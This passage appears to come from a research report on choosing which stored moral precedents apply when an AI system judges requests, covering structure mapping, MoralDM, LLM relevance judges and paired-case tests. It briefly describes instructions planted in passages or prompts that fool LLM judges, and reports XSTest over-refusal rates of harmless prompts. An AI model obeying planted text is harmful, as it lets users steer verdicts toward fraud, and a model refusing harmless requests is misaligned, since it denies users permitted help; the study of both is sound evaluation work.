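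3. **Match the links.** In both cases the deception prevents an act, and the act would harm the person deceived. Paying therefore corresponds to driving.
4. **Carry over the rest.** B also contains a verdict, "help", which depends on these relations. Structure-mapping theory calls a fact that is present in one case and missing from the other a *candidate inference*. Here the inference is that the system should help with N.

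The third step is hard because paying and driving are different relations, and matching them requires redescribing both as "does something dangerous". Gick and Holyoak had the same difficulty with capturing a fortress and destroying a tumour, and they assumed that readers see both as overcoming something. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) call this redescription *rerepresentation* in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*. A program that matches only identical relations will miss the match, but if it redescribes relations too freely, it can match almost anything.

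In A, a son poses as the bank so that his father signs over his house. The father corresponds to the grandmother in N, and signing over the house corresponds to paying the money. But the son would have to correspond to both the user, because both deceive a relative, and the man online, because both receive the property. A one-to-one mapping doesn't allow that. Another difference is that the deception causes the transfer in A but prevents it in N.

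A does match N almost completely if the son corresponds to the man online, who is presumably deceiving the grandmother for her money. A is then a good precedent for judging that man, and "refuse" would be the right answer if he were asking for help. A system for judging requests therefore has to match the user in one case with the user in the other before it matches anything else.

Alignment also separates N from the fraudulent version with the new account number, two cases that cosine similarity barely distinguished. In the fraud, the deception causes a payment to the user, as in A. Alignment does not settle the dispute about posing, however. B contains neither an impersonation nor a third person, so these parts of N have no counterpart and the mapping leaves them out. Someone who thinks posing matters will say the mapping omits the decisive fact.

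### A cheap count before the alignment

Aligning a new case with every stored one takes a lot of computing. Forbus, Gentner and Law (1994) proposed a two-stage model of human memory called MAC/FAC, for "many are called but few are chosen". The first stage reduces each case to a *content vector*, a list of how often each kind of item occurs in the case, with no record of how the items connect. The score for two cases is the dot product of their vectors. At most three cases go on to the second stage, where a program called the Structure-Mapping Engine aligns each of them with the new case and scores the result.

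The first stage can discard B even from a small store. Suppose the description of N contains each of these ten items once: dementia, relative, property, transfer, deception, posing, message, prevention, cause and harm. The stored cases are A, B, C and D, where D is the note that reminds a grandmother not to give out her card number. A and C each contain "cause" twice, because the deception causes the transfer and the transfer causes the harm. This encoding is invented, and others are possible.

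| Stored case | Items shared with N | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A: pose as the bank to get the father's house | all except prevention; cause counts twice | 10 |
| C: pose as the grandmother to raise an allowance | all except prevention; cause counts twice | 10 |
| D: reminder note about the card number | all except deception and posing | 8 |
| B: tell the drunk friend that his car is at the garage | deception, message, prevention, cause, harm | 5 |

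A, C and D take the three places, so B never reaches the second stage, which would have given it a good score. The second stage would probably choose D, in which a message also prevents a harmful transfer, and the system would then help with N. As with the nearest-neighbour vote, the answer to a question about deception would depend on a case about a reminder note.

Counting only relations, without the people and objects, improves B's ranking but still leaves out who deceives whom. If the relations are transfer, deception, posing, prevention, cause and harm, A and C score 6 and B and D score 4, so B ties with D for the last place. In a larger store, many cases about deceiving relatives would score above B.

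### MoralDM and the two bombs

Morteza Dehghani and colleagues applied structure mapping to moral choices in MoralDM, a 2008 program that combined fixed rules with comparisons to solved dilemmas. The program aligned a new dilemma with every stored one and took the choice most of them suggested, but followed the rules if the two methods disagreed. In *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, Blass and Forbus (2015) replaced the exhaustive comparison with MAC/FAC and based the choice on the retrieved case.

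The researchers used eight dilemmas from an earlier psychological study, similar to the problem of whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. A language program turned simplified versions of the texts into formal statements, and the researchers corrected some by hand, for example where they had to add that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die. Rules then added facts about each choice: how many people it affected, whether it was an action or an omission, whether it broke a *protected value* such as the ban on killing, and whether any harm was a means of preventing the worse outcome or only a side effect. Each stored dilemma also included the choice that most people in the original study had approved and the facts that justified it.

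When MAC/FAC retrieved a stored dilemma, the program carried the choice made in that dilemma over to the new one as a candidate inference. If the mapping implied something that contradicted the program's information about the new dilemma, the program rejected that mapping and tried the next.

Blass and Forbus also tested *generalisations*, which a program called SAGE made by merging similar dilemmas, replacing their particular people and objects with abstract ones, and recording how often each fact occurred. Facts that occurred in only a few of the merged dilemmas no longer counted in comparisons. The researchers tested each of the eight dilemmas using every possible selection of the other seven as the store.

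Searching generalisations alone worked as well as comparing the new dilemma with every stored case, and both were always right when all seven other dilemmas were in the store. The original MoralDM had reached at most 75 per cent on the same eight dilemmas. With five or more stored dilemmas, searching individual cases did somewhat worse than searching generalisations. It also needed a second retrieval 35 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for generalisations. Blass and Forbus think generalisations helped because they left out details such as bombs and trolleys, which could otherwise distort the search.

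The results provide little evidence about false matches, because the consistency check meant the program could give only the right answer or no answer. Blass and Forbus call the results preliminary, since all eight dilemmas depend on the same moral distinction.

That distinction is clearest in one pair of dilemmas. In both, a bomb in a restaurant is about to kill nine guests. In one version, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the other, somebody could throw one guest onto the bomb, which would kill that guest and save the nine. People generally accepted the first action and rejected the second. The usual explanation is the *principle of double effect*, which permits some harm as a side effect of preventing a greater harm but forbids causing it as a means. Blass and Forbus acknowledge that later experiments have cast doubt on whether this principle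 explains people's judgements.

The two versions share the restaurant, the bomb, the numbers and most of their causal structure. They differ in one causal link: the guest's death only accompanies the rescue of the nine in the first version, but saves them in the second. A relational description can include that link, but a score that adds up all the matching relations will still be high. Structure mapping can therefore also produce false matches, between cases that share nearly all their structure but differ in the one relation that decides the verdict.

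The program handled the bombs because its rules had already marked whether each death was a means or a side effect. The rules didn't specify how this distinction affected the verdict. The program learned that from the stored dilemmas, which makes the method less circular than it may look. It is a small working example of a search that checks for a feature without a preset assumption about which verdict the feature supports. For N, somebody would have to write a similar rule that marks whom a deception benefits.

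Generalisations may be harder to form in a realistic store. B and the case of the confused patient and the busy road could be merged into something like "the user deceives a person with impaired judgement, which keeps that person safe". Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) suggest that people who study several examples may form a general rule that they can apply more easily than any one example. Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), in *Reviving inert knowledge*, argue that such abstraction helps people retrieve past events by their relations. But SAGE uses MAC/FAC to find dilemmas to merge, and in a store of thousands, its quick count might never bring the drunk friend and the busy road together. This problem could hardly arise with only eight dilemmas.

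### Language models and story analogies

A language model can compare two stories without anyone encoding them. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models match stories by structure rather than surface similarity, using 360 questions from a collection called StoryAnalogy. Each question gave a source story and two candidates, one analogous to the source and one that shared many of its nouns. The researchers asked each question twice, swapping the order of the candidates, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the analogy both times. Random guessing would succeed a quarter of the time.

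Llama-2-13b-chat got 150 questions right (42 per cent), Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct got 197 (55 per cent), and Gemma-2-9B-it got 219 (61 per cent). These are small models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to the best models of 2026.

Lee and colleagues then compared the models' internal representations of the words in two stories, counting how often a word from each story were each other's closest match. In one analogous pair, "water" matched "air" and "house" matched "lungs". When a model answered correctly, the source was more closely aligned with the analogy than with the lookalike, but when it answered wrongly, the reverse was true in most of its layers. The errors therefore resemble false matches, though these correlations don't establish that poor alignment caused them.

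In separate tests with short analogies, such as "*Persuasion* is to Jane Austen as *1984* is to ___", Lee and colleagues replaced the first pair in failed questions with a pair from a question that the model had answered correctly. This fixed at most 38 per cent of the failures. They conclude that models often fail to apply a relation even when they have represented it, whereas people usually apply a relation easily once they have it. A model could fail in the same way with a precedent, recognising why people approved of B but not applying that reason to N.

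Larger models do better at matching by relational structure. Petersen and colleagues describe a study by Zhivar Sourati and others in which six models had to choose the narrative analogous to a given one. GPT-4 came close to human performance when the right answer was also similar on the surface. Models did worst when the right answer looked different from the given narrative and the wrong one looked similar, just as B looks different from N and A looks similar to it. Petersen and colleagues also describe a study in which researchers gave 13 models stories from the experiments of Gentner and colleagues. Versions of GPT-4 and Claude were consistently among the best.

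High scores on famous stories may partly reflect memory. Duncker's puzzle has been in print since 1945 and has thousands of citations. Petersen and colleagues report that GPT-3 did well on several well-known analogy tests, but that critics found models failed on modified versions. Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, therefore wrote new tasks, in which people and models had to work out how words such as "square" and "rectangle" correspond to strings of letters. The best models matched human performance in several conditions. But adding an irrelevant line, such as one about a pillow, or changing the order of the lines disrupted these models more than it disrupted people.

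Tests with moral stories are rare. Petersen and colleagues describe ePiC, a collection that pairs narratives with proverbs, in which a model has to find the proverb with the same moral. This task comes closer to measuring shared reasons than counting nouns does, but a proverb's moral is usually a lesson about life, such as "every cloud has a silver lining." Two stories can teach the same lesson even if the person in one acted well and the person in the other acted badly. Blass and Forbus hoped to extend their program to Aesop's fables, where the same difficulty would arise.

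### Recognising an analogy and finding one

All the story tests above include the right answer among the model's options. Petersen and colleagues point out that choosing from a list involves no retrieval. A model that picks B over A when given both might still fail to retrieve B, like the students who could use the fortress story but didn't think of it.

A small error rate also matters more in a large store. Suppose a model reads every case in a store of 10,000 and wrongly accepts one unrelated case in a hundred. It would accept about 100 unrelated cases, and if only five cases shared the decisive reasons, those five would make up less than a twentieth of its selection. The same 99 per cent accuracy on pairs would look excellent in a test with two candidates.

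Developers have one advantage over the psychologists' students, because a computer doesn't have to search as people do. MAC/FAC reproduces the weakness of human memory on purpose. Blass and Forbus call exhaustive alignment intractable for a memory of human size, but a store of a few thousand moral cases is much smaller, and aligning N with all of them may well be feasible. Encoding is probably the greater obstacle, as it was for factors. The description of N, for example, would have to include whom the deception protects, which the reader has to infer from the user's words.

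### When surface cues are a good guide

Forbus and colleagues observe that many remindings are neither brilliant nor superficial. For example, a bicycle reminds someone of another bicycle, and the two work in similar ways. If most things that look alike also share their structure, then surface cues provide a sensible first guess with little effort. The hawk experiments are compatible with this. Stories that shared characters, events and plot with the original reminded people of it 56 per cent of the time, so when the experimenters supplied equal numbers of good and bad matches, surface cues led people to each about equally often. Good matches may be far more common outside the laboratory.

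Surface similarity is a useful cue for retrieval if cases that look alike usually share a relational structure too, but that may not be true in a store of moral cases. The more variations a store contains that change one detail of a case, as the Washington team's do, the less a shared surface indicates about the verdict. A user who wants help with a fraud also has a reason to make the request look like one that people have approved. Surface similarity is still a good cue for ordinary requests on topics where nearly every verdict is the same.

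Experts may depend on surface cues less than students do. Blass and Forbus cite a 1988 study by Laura Novick to claim that experts don't retrieve lookalikes as other people do. But Gentner and colleagues say that expert mathematicians in the same study also often thought of a lookalike problem at first, though they rejected it sooner than novices did. If this is right, expertise improves how people judge retrieved cases more than how they retrieve them. An expert reviewer, or a model with comparable skill, would then quickly reject A but still need a way to find B.

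## Language models as judges of which cases apply

When the relevance judge is a language model, the system gives it the new prompt, one retrieved case and an instruction, and the model outputs "relevant" or "not relevant". The system repeats this for every case in the retrieval window and discards those labeled "not relevant".

### The Case Law Grounding experiment

Chen and Zhang tested this step with people and with a language model, on two tasks where the right answer depends on whose standards apply. In the first, the judge decides whether to keep or remove a Reddit comment, and the right answer is what the community's moderators did. The comments came from r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In the second, the judge rates how toxic a social media post is, from 1 to 5, and the right answer is the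 rating a particular group of people gave it. The experiment with people used two such groups. Members of both had often seen toxic posts, but only members of the second had been targets of them.

Chen and Zhang chose items that were meant to be hard. For the toxicity task, they picked posts on which different groups disagreed but the members of each group mostly agreed. They split each set into about 100 stored cases and about 100 new items. For each new item, the system retrieved the 15 stored cases with the highest cosine similarity, using embeddings from a general-purpose OpenAI model.

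Ninety-five people took part, 60 through the survey site Prolific and 35 from Reddit. Some saw the retrieved cases and marked each as a precedent or as not applying. The others used written rules to give a verdict directly. For the Reddit task, these rules were the community's published guidelines.

A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family also did both jobs. Its instructions for judging cases described a past decision as relevant if the new comment "exhibits some similarities to the past comment", and included a direction to think step by step. The model was then given the new comment, one past comment and the moderator's decision on it, and had to judge whether the past comment should be considered.

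The system gave the new item the most common verdict among the chosen precedents. If verdicts tied, it used the closest precedent's verdict. If the judge rejected all the retrieved cases, the system treated their verdicts as tied at zero votes, so the closest case decided the outcome even though the judge had rejected it.

These are the results for people with all 15 cases:

| Group | Accuracy with written rules | Accuracy with cases | Gain in points |
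|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, raters never targeted | 56.0% | 72.1% | 16.1 |
| Toxicity, raters who had been targeted | 29.3% | 49.0% | 19.7 |
| r/Coronavirus | 66.7% | 90.0% | 23.3 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 68.9% | 72.2% | 3.3 |
| r/Games | 73.3% | 89.3% | 16.0 |

The gain for r/AmItheAsshole was small enough to be due to chance. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators tend to be lenient in ambiguous cases, such as stories that might be made up, which leaves less for precedents to clarify.

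The language model was tested on all the new items, including those that people had not judged. The test also added a third group of toxicity raters, who had not been targets of toxic posts or seen them often. The model was more accurate with cases than with written rules in all six groups, by 9.2 to 30.0 points.

The r/AmItheAsshole task was to moderate comments, not to judge who had behaved badly. In an earlier draft of the paper, 156 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers took part across two tasks, one of which was to make that moral judgment about people who had posted their conflicts. Cases raised accuracy on that task by 9.6 points for the workers and by 25 points for the model. Agreement between workers also rose, but only to 0.131 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So people who used cases matched the community's moral verdicts more often than people who used rules,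 but they still disagreed with one another a great deal.

### How much the judge contributed

These gains come from using cases instead of rules, and most seem to come from the retrieval. Chen and Zhang also calculated the verdict that a simple majority of the retrieved cases would give, with no judge. The people who selected precedents were not significantly more accurate than this nearest-neighbour vote, and the model's selections improved accuracy little or not at all.

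Selection did help in a few places. The accuracy of the plain vote dipped at a window of 3 in r/Coronavirus and at a window of 10 in r/Games, probably because the wider search had let in distracting cases. Human selection smoothed out these dips. Chen and Zhang conclude that such failures were rare in their data, and that improving the quality of the stored cases may help more than improving selection.

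Chen and Zhang compared windows of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 retrieved cases. A narrow window can leave out a useful precedent, while a wide one adds more cases to judge. Oddly, accuracy for the raters who had been targets of toxic posts fell whenever the window was wider than one, with or without a judge. The search can't have been worse for this group than for the other, because both had the same posts and retrieved cases and differed only in the ratings attached to them. Chen and Zhang think that the targeted raters' judgements depend more on context. If so, two posts that count as alike for one group may not be alike for the other, and a single ordering by cosine similarity can't serve both.

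Chen and Zhang also looked at whether precedents need to be binding. After marking the cases, participants gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had chosen. In r/Games and r/AmItheAsshole, these free verdicts could be as accurate as the binding ones if the window was the right size. In the other three groups, they were often no better than verdicts based on written rules, and sometimes worse. Participants in those three groups predicted their group's verdict better when the system held them to the precedents than when they used the precedents as background.

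A judge adds so little to a plain vote partly because a large majority usually remains the majority even when comments are selected at random. Suppose that moderators kept 12 of the 15 retrieved comments and removed three, and that the judge tosses a coin to decide whether each comment is relevant. The majority of the comments it selects will still be "keep" about 98 per cent of the time. If the split is nine to six, the random selection agrees with the larger side about 70 per cent of the time and produces a tie another 15 per cent of the time. So good judgement about relevance can change the outcome only when the retrieved comments are fairly evenly divided.

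The same arithmetic affects the figures for agreement. In the three Reddit communities, people who used cases agreed with one another far more than people who used rules. In r/Games, for example, agreement was 0.737 with cases and 0.139 with rules, on the same scale as before. This benefits a community that wants predictable moderation. But everyone was choosing from the same 15 cases, and people who picked quite different precedents could easily arrive at the same majority.

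The small store probably helped the plain vote as well. The window held fifteen of about 100 stored cases, roughly a seventh, so it had a good chance of including a useful precedent. The same share of a store of 10,000 would be 1,500 cases, which is a lot for any judge to read for every prompt.

### A right verdict from the wrong precedent

The experiment shows that precedents can help people and models predict a group's verdicts. It is much weaker evidence that people or models can recognise a relevant precedent, for three reasons.

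The prompt's wording, "some similarities", fits almost any retrieved case, since the search selects cases for their similarity to the new one. A model that followed this wording literally would accept A, the request to pose as the father's bank, as a precedent for N, the message that ends the grandmother's online romance, because both involve dementia, property and posing as someone else. Under Chen and Zhang's stricter definition of a precedent, the argument for the old verdict must also apply to the new case. The model wasn't given that definition but did about as well as people, which suggests either that it applied a stricter test than the prompt stated or that the judge's strictness made little difference to the score.

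The judge also sees the old verdict. A model that has already decided N deserves "refuse" can call the refused cases relevant and the approved ones irrelevant, using the stored cases only to support its own verdict. One could check for this by hiding the stored verdicts and seeing whether the selections change. But showing the verdicts can also help the judge. A lawyer reads the outcome of an old case along with its facts because the outcome helps to show which facts mattered, and if the store holds no explanations, the judge has little other evidence of this.

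Chen and Zhang define precedents as cases that fall on the same side of the decision boundary as the new one. This definition invites the same shortcut, because anyone applying it must already know the verdict in the new case and so doesn't need a precedent.

Finally, a selection counts as successful if it leads to the right verdict. In the fraudulent version of N, the message gives the grandmother a new account number. A judge might select A, where a son exploits his father's dementia, or a refused request about nerve agents. Both lead to "refuse", so both count as hits, even though the nerve agent request is unrelated. Conversely, if moderators removed a comment they would normally keep, a judge that chose exactly the right precedents would score a miss.

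Chen and Zhang's plot includes a line showing the highest accuracy that any selection from the retrieved cases could have reached. This limit also depends on the cases' verdicts rather than their relevance, because a selector that knew the answer could reach it by picking any case with the right verdict, however unrelated. If "keep" and "remove" were equally common and the 15 cases were drawn at random, all 15 would have the wrong verdict only about once in 33,000 times. The gap between a judge's accuracy and this line therefore doesn't measure how many precedents the judge misjudged.

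The rule for empty selections adds another complication. Suppose the window for N contains A, C, D and B, in order of closeness. C is the letter that raises the user's own allowance, D is the harmless note about the card number, and B is the text to the drunk friend.

| Judge | Accepts | Verdict on N |
|---|---|---|
| Very lenient | A, C, D, B | tied two to two, so A decides: refuse |
| Very strict | none | all tied with no votes, so A decides: refuse |
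| Follows the reasons | B | help |

The verdict here is the same whether the judge accepts every case or rejects every case, and it rests on the same false match. It would be safer to treat an empty selection as a sign that the store has no precedent and pass the prompt to a person or to the written rules, but that requires a judge whose rejections are trustworthy.

Chen and Zhang suggest letting people mark a case as relevant but wrongly decided, so that the community can reconsider it. This would also make the judge's answers easier to interpret. With just two answers available, someone who thinks the drunk friend's companion should have been refused can say so only by calling B irrelevant to N, which confuses disagreement about the verdict with disagreement about whether the cases are similar.

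### Singly, in pairs or as a list

Chen and Zhang's model judged cases one at a time. This method is simple, and the verdict on one case can't affect the verdict on the next. But the model can't compare cases with each other, so it needs a consistent threshold for relevance.

A judge can instead compare two cases and select the one more relevant to the new prompt. People often find comparisons easier than absolute ratings. But comparing every pair among 15 cases takes 105 judgements, or 210 if the system presents each pair in both orders. Comparisons also only rank the cases, so either A or D will rank higher even if neither is a precedent for N.

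Researchers who build search engines have studied both arrangements, because they need relevance labels for huge numbers of documents and would like language models to supply them. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four small open models with the trained human assessors who had graded passages for two standard collections of search queries. The models were lenient when they judged passages one at a time as relevant or not. They accepted passages that the assessors had rejected in 19 to 45 per cent of all judgements, and rejected passages that the assessors had accepted in only 2 to 11 per cent.

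Qwen-3-8B, the largest of the four models, had a false-acceptance rate of about 21 per cent and a false-rejection rate of about 6 per cent on the 2019 collection. If those rates carried over to a window of 15 stored cases, it would wrongly accept about three and wrongly reject about one. A lenient judge mostly leaves false matches in place, and a judge that accepts everything turns the procedure back into a nearest-neighbour vote.

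The models' main problem in comparing pairs of passages was inconsistency. Yu and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and counted a tie when the preferred passage changed with the order, which happened in 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. Even when one passage was among the best for its query and the other was irrelevant, the models failed to distinguish them nearly a third of the time. But when the preference was the same in both orders, it was correct in 85 to 93 per cent of those pairs. Paired comparison therefore looks useful for a system that can ask twice and ignore the answers that change.

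The models' confidence did not show which answers to ignore. When judging passages one at a time as relevant or not, all four models assigned their answers an average probability above 95 per cent, whether the answers were right or wrong. In about three quarters of the tied pairs, a model was more than 95 per cent confident in both of its contradictory answers. A developer who planned to send only the doubtful cases to a human reviewer would therefore have trouble using confidence to find them.

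A third arrangement is to give the judge the whole window as a list. Yu and colleagues didn't test this, so the case for it is only theoretical. A list needs only one call to the model, and it lets the judge compare cases. Someone who reads A, C and B together can notice that the user profits in both refused cases but not in the approved one, which is hard to notice from A alone. But a list of 14 refusals and one approval may make the approval look like a mistake, and a model that is sensitive to the order of two passages may well be sensitive to the order of 15.

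### Shared words and planted instructions

A judge is most useful if it corrects the errors of the search, so it matters whether it makes the same errors. Yu and colleagues tested this with passages that both the assessors and the models had labelled irrelevant. They added one sentence to the start of each passage and asked the models to judge it again. For the query "do goldfish grow", there were three versions:

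- a sentence that answered the question without using its words, by saying that these orange cyprinids keep increasing in size
- a sentence that used "goldfish" and "grow" but only as an example of words grouped together
- the query itself, with nothing added

The first version raised the grade, as it should have, but usually only to the middle of the scale. The second should have made no difference. It had little effect on Qwen, but raised Gemma-3-4B's grades about as much as a real answer did. The third had the largest effect. Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the top grade once they contained the query, while Qwen and Mistral-7B were less susceptible.

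Both kinds of error matter for N, because giving too much credit for shared words favours A, and giving too little credit for the same content in other words counts against B. The models also gave lower grades when Yu and colleagues had passages shortened without changing their meaning. A stored case of one sentence, like B, might then be graded below a longer case only because of its length.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) reports that many models, including competitive ones, could wrongly label a passage relevant because it contained the query words, even when the rest of it was random words. Many models also followed instructions planted in the passage. The author of a web page could exploit this in a search engine. People have presumably checked the texts in a store of cases, but the judge also reads the new prompt, which the user writes. A user who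 wants help with a fraud could add a line saying that the request is just like ones that people have approved.

Leniency may not be a permanent feature of language models. Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) found in *LLMs as Assessors* that some models were too ready to call a document relevant, while larger and more modern ones were too reluctant. In a store of cases, a reluctant judge would remove more false matches but also reject more unfamiliar-looking precedents such as B. A developer who switches to a newer model could therefore replace one error with the other and not notice unless somebody tests for both.

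All of this evidence is indirect. In search, a passage is relevant if it helps to answer the query, which depends largely on whether it is about the right subject. A and N are about much the same subject but may still call for opposite verdicts. Judging which cases apply is therefore harder than judging search results, and the leniency of small models in search is a reason for concern. But the four models in Yu and colleagues' study have three to eight billion parameters, far fewer than the models a developer would probably use in 2026.

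### Picking out the features that matter

A model has to notice the features that could be reasons before it can judge whether the reason for an old verdict applies to a new prompt. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested the ability to notice such features separately from the ability to reach a verdict.

Two experiments tested six models, including GPT-4o, o1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Each model read 12 short moral scenarios. For each one, it listed up to five relevant features, described how much each feature mattered and why, recommended an action, and named any further information that would help. Lay people answered the same questions. Nearly 600 other people then compared answers in pairs, without an answer key, and chose the better one on each point.

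The scenarios in the first experiment came from published collections and contained few irrelevant details. In one, a reviewer with a large following must decide whether to publicly criticise a product she thinks is harmful, at the risk of her relationship with the company. None of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five questions, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

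For the second experiment, Kilov and colleagues took scenarios from an unpublished collection and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded words and surround the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. In one, a volunteer named Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a cat. It has rained, a train goes by and dogs are barking. The family's three young children are thin, wear clothes with holes in them, and try to hug him. The most important question is whether someone is neglecting the children, which Ethan did not come to assess.

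Three of the six models now did significantly worse than lay people at identifying the relevant features. Kilov and colleagues report the results as Bradley–Terry coefficients, which turn many paired comparisons into one score *β* for each competitor. With the lay people's score fixed at zero, the probability that an assessor prefers a model's answer to a lay person's is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*β*))

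| Model | *β*, tidy scenarios | *P* | *β*, cluttered scenarios | *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 53% | −0.35 | 41% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | 54% | −0.14 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 58% | not significant | |
| o1 | 0.24 | 56% | not significant | |

Gemini 1.5 Flash did not differ significantly from lay people on the tidy scenarios and scored −0.21 on the cluttered ones, or about 45 per cent. Claude and Gemini were also worse at weighing the features. No model was significantly worse at giving reasons for the features it had listed or at reaching a clear conclusion.

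The reversal is interesting but not dramatic, since even Claude's answers won about two comparisons in five. The lay people also had an advantage, because the researchers used the best of several human answers for each scenario but the first answer from each model. The clutter may be only part of the explanation, because the new scenarios were also unpublished, so they couldn't have been in the models' training data, and most of the second set of assessors lived in the UK rather than North America. GPT-4o, which wrote the cluttered versions, was one of the models that did about as well as the lay people.

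Professional philosophers also took part in the second experiment, and their answers did no better than the lay people's. Perhaps moral training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps lay assessors don't reward what philosophers are good at. If the second explanation is right, the assessors' preferences are also a less reliable guide to the quality of the models' answers.

All six models date from early 2025 or before, and today's are much stronger, so the ranking is probably out of date. The difference between the two kinds of text is likely to remain relevant. Stored cases have often been edited, like the scenarios in the first experiment. Real users' prompts are more like those in the second, with the decisive fact in a subordinate clause or left out. A benchmark that uses edited text for both stored cases and prompts would overstate how well the relevance judge performs.

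### Naming the decisive feature first

The judge in Case Law Grounding records whether a case applies but not why. Chen and Zhang left out the reasons because writing a full argument for every case takes too much work. The work matters less when a language model does the writing, so a developer could require the model to name the feature that decided the old case before recording whether that case applies.

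The wording of the question then matters a good deal. The table shows how a careful person, not a model, might answer three versions of it for N.

| Question | A (refuse) | B (help) | D (help) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the two cases have some similarities? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does the reason for the old verdict apply to the new prompt? | no, the user doesn't profit | yes, it protects someone from harm | yes, it protects someone from harm |
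| Does the new prompt contain anything against that verdict that the old case lacked? | – | perhaps, posing as someone else | yes, deception |

The first question excludes none of the cases. The second excludes A but wrongly keeps D, which the third excludes. Together, the second and third questions are an informal version of the a fortiori test for factors and, like that test, they do not resolve the dispute about B.

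Naming a feature makes the judge's reasoning easier to check, but the named feature can still be wrong. If the judge's output gives posing as someone else as the reason for the verdict in A, the judge will treat A as a precedent for N, and nothing in A's text or verdict will prove that reason wrong. A reviewer could at least see and challenge the reason, which isn't possible when the output is only "relevant".

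Saha and colleagues come closest to measuring how often a model's stated grounds match those of people. They used 120 queries and a set of Wikipedia articles in which human assessors had highlighted every passage that answered the query. They gave the models six worked examples and asked them to extract the relevant passages. The models often chose different passages from the assessors. They had particular trouble when only one short passage in a long article was relevant, and when the relevant text was scattered. A model can therefore correctly judge a document relevant but pick the wrong passages, and a system that scores only the final label will count this as a success.

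Neither Saha and colleagues nor Kilov and colleagues compared judges that name a feature first with judges that don't, so their results don't show whether naming one first improves the answer. There is reason to expect some improvement, because a model produces its answer one word at a time, with each word depending on those before it. A feature named at the start can therefore influence the answer, while an explanation added afterwards can't. But a model may also be biased towards answering "relevant" from the beginning and name whatever feature would support that.

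Separating the two tasks would make this harder. A model, or the people who gave the verdict, could write down the reason for each stored case before any new prompt arrives, and the judge would only have to check whether that reason applies. Reviewing one reason for each case is also less work for people than reviewing one for each comparison. But a case can have several reasons, any of which would have been enough for the verdict. Someone who records that the son in A stands to gain a house may not think to add that his father would never have agreed to it, and a later prompt might share only the second reason.

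## Testing for both errors with paired cases

Developers usually score a system that consults stored cases by how often its verdicts agree with people's. That score doesn't distinguish false matches from missed matches. Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. For 900 of them, every nearby stored case has the right verdict, so nearly any method succeeds. Another 50 have a stored near-copy whose verdict is wrong for the prompt, and the last 50 have only one good precedent, on a different topic. One method follows every misleading near-copy but finds all the distant precedents. A second ignores the near-copies but finds none of the distant precedents. Each gets 50 prompts wrong and is 95 per cent accurate, but the first needs a stricter relevance judge and the second needs a better search.

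A method can also reach the right verdict from the wrong precedent. If the second method does so in half of the cases where it misses a distant precedent, its accuracy rises to 97.5 per cent.

### Triples and two error rates

A more direct test uses three texts: a new prompt *x*, a case *p* that shares its reasons, and a case *q* that shares only its topic. The method passes if

score(*x*, *p*) > score(*x*, *q*)

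The three cases can be tested with N (the message to the grandmother) as *x*, B (the drunk friend's case) as *p* and A (the father's house) as *q*. Cosine similarity fails because it scores A above B, at 0.82 to 0.41 in the invented scores. HYPO's ordering passes with the original five factors, but not when the sixth, posing as someone else, is added, because it then ranks neither A nor B above the other.

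A method that ranks cases at random passes half the triples on average, and it will pass 60 or more out of 100 about 3 per cent of the time. A failure doesn't show whether *q* scored too high or *p* too low. A pass may make no practical difference, because if *p* ranks 400th in the store and *q* ranks 500th, a window of 15 contains neither.

A better test therefore runs the whole system on a full store and counts the two errors separately. The *false-match rate* is the share of minimal pairs in which the system, given one text as the prompt, accepts the other as a precedent. The *missed-match rate* is the share of distant pairs in which it does not accept the other. The results in this table are invented and assume 200 pairs of each kind.

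| Method | Minimal pairs accepted | False-match rate | Distant pairs missed | Missed-match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine search, no judge | 184 | 92% | 170 | 85% |
| Cosine search, strict judge | 50 | 25% | 178 | 89% |
| Factor matching | 24 | 12% | 80 | 40% |
| Accept every case | 200 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| Accept no case | 0 | 0% | 200 | 100% |

The strict judge removes 134 false matches, but it also rejects eight of the 30 distant precedents that the search found. No judge could bring the missed-match rate below 85 per cent, because the other 170 precedents never reach it. Both rates are necessary because a useless method can get a perfect score on either one, as the last two rows show.

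Cosine search without a judge has a worse average than accepting no case at all. This is possible because the pairs were chosen to be hard for a search by wording. The rates therefore don't estimate how often ordinary users would encounter these errors, which also depends on how many of their prompts are of these kinds.

### XSTest and its successors

Researchers have written many minimal pairs to study chatbots that refuse harmless requests. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote 250 safe prompts by hand that sound like unsafe ones, such as a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. They then made small edits to turn these into 200 unsafe contrasts, for example by replacing the process with a person. The safe prompts come in ten types of 25, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, violence in video games, and private details of fictional characters.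 Six types have a contrast for each safe prompt, and the other four have one for every two.

The table gives the share of prompts that models from 2023 refused wholly or partly.

| Model | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe contrasts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, original system prompt | 59.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2, no system prompt | 29.6% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B, no system prompt | 1.6% | 36% |
| GPT-4 | 8.4% | 99.5% |

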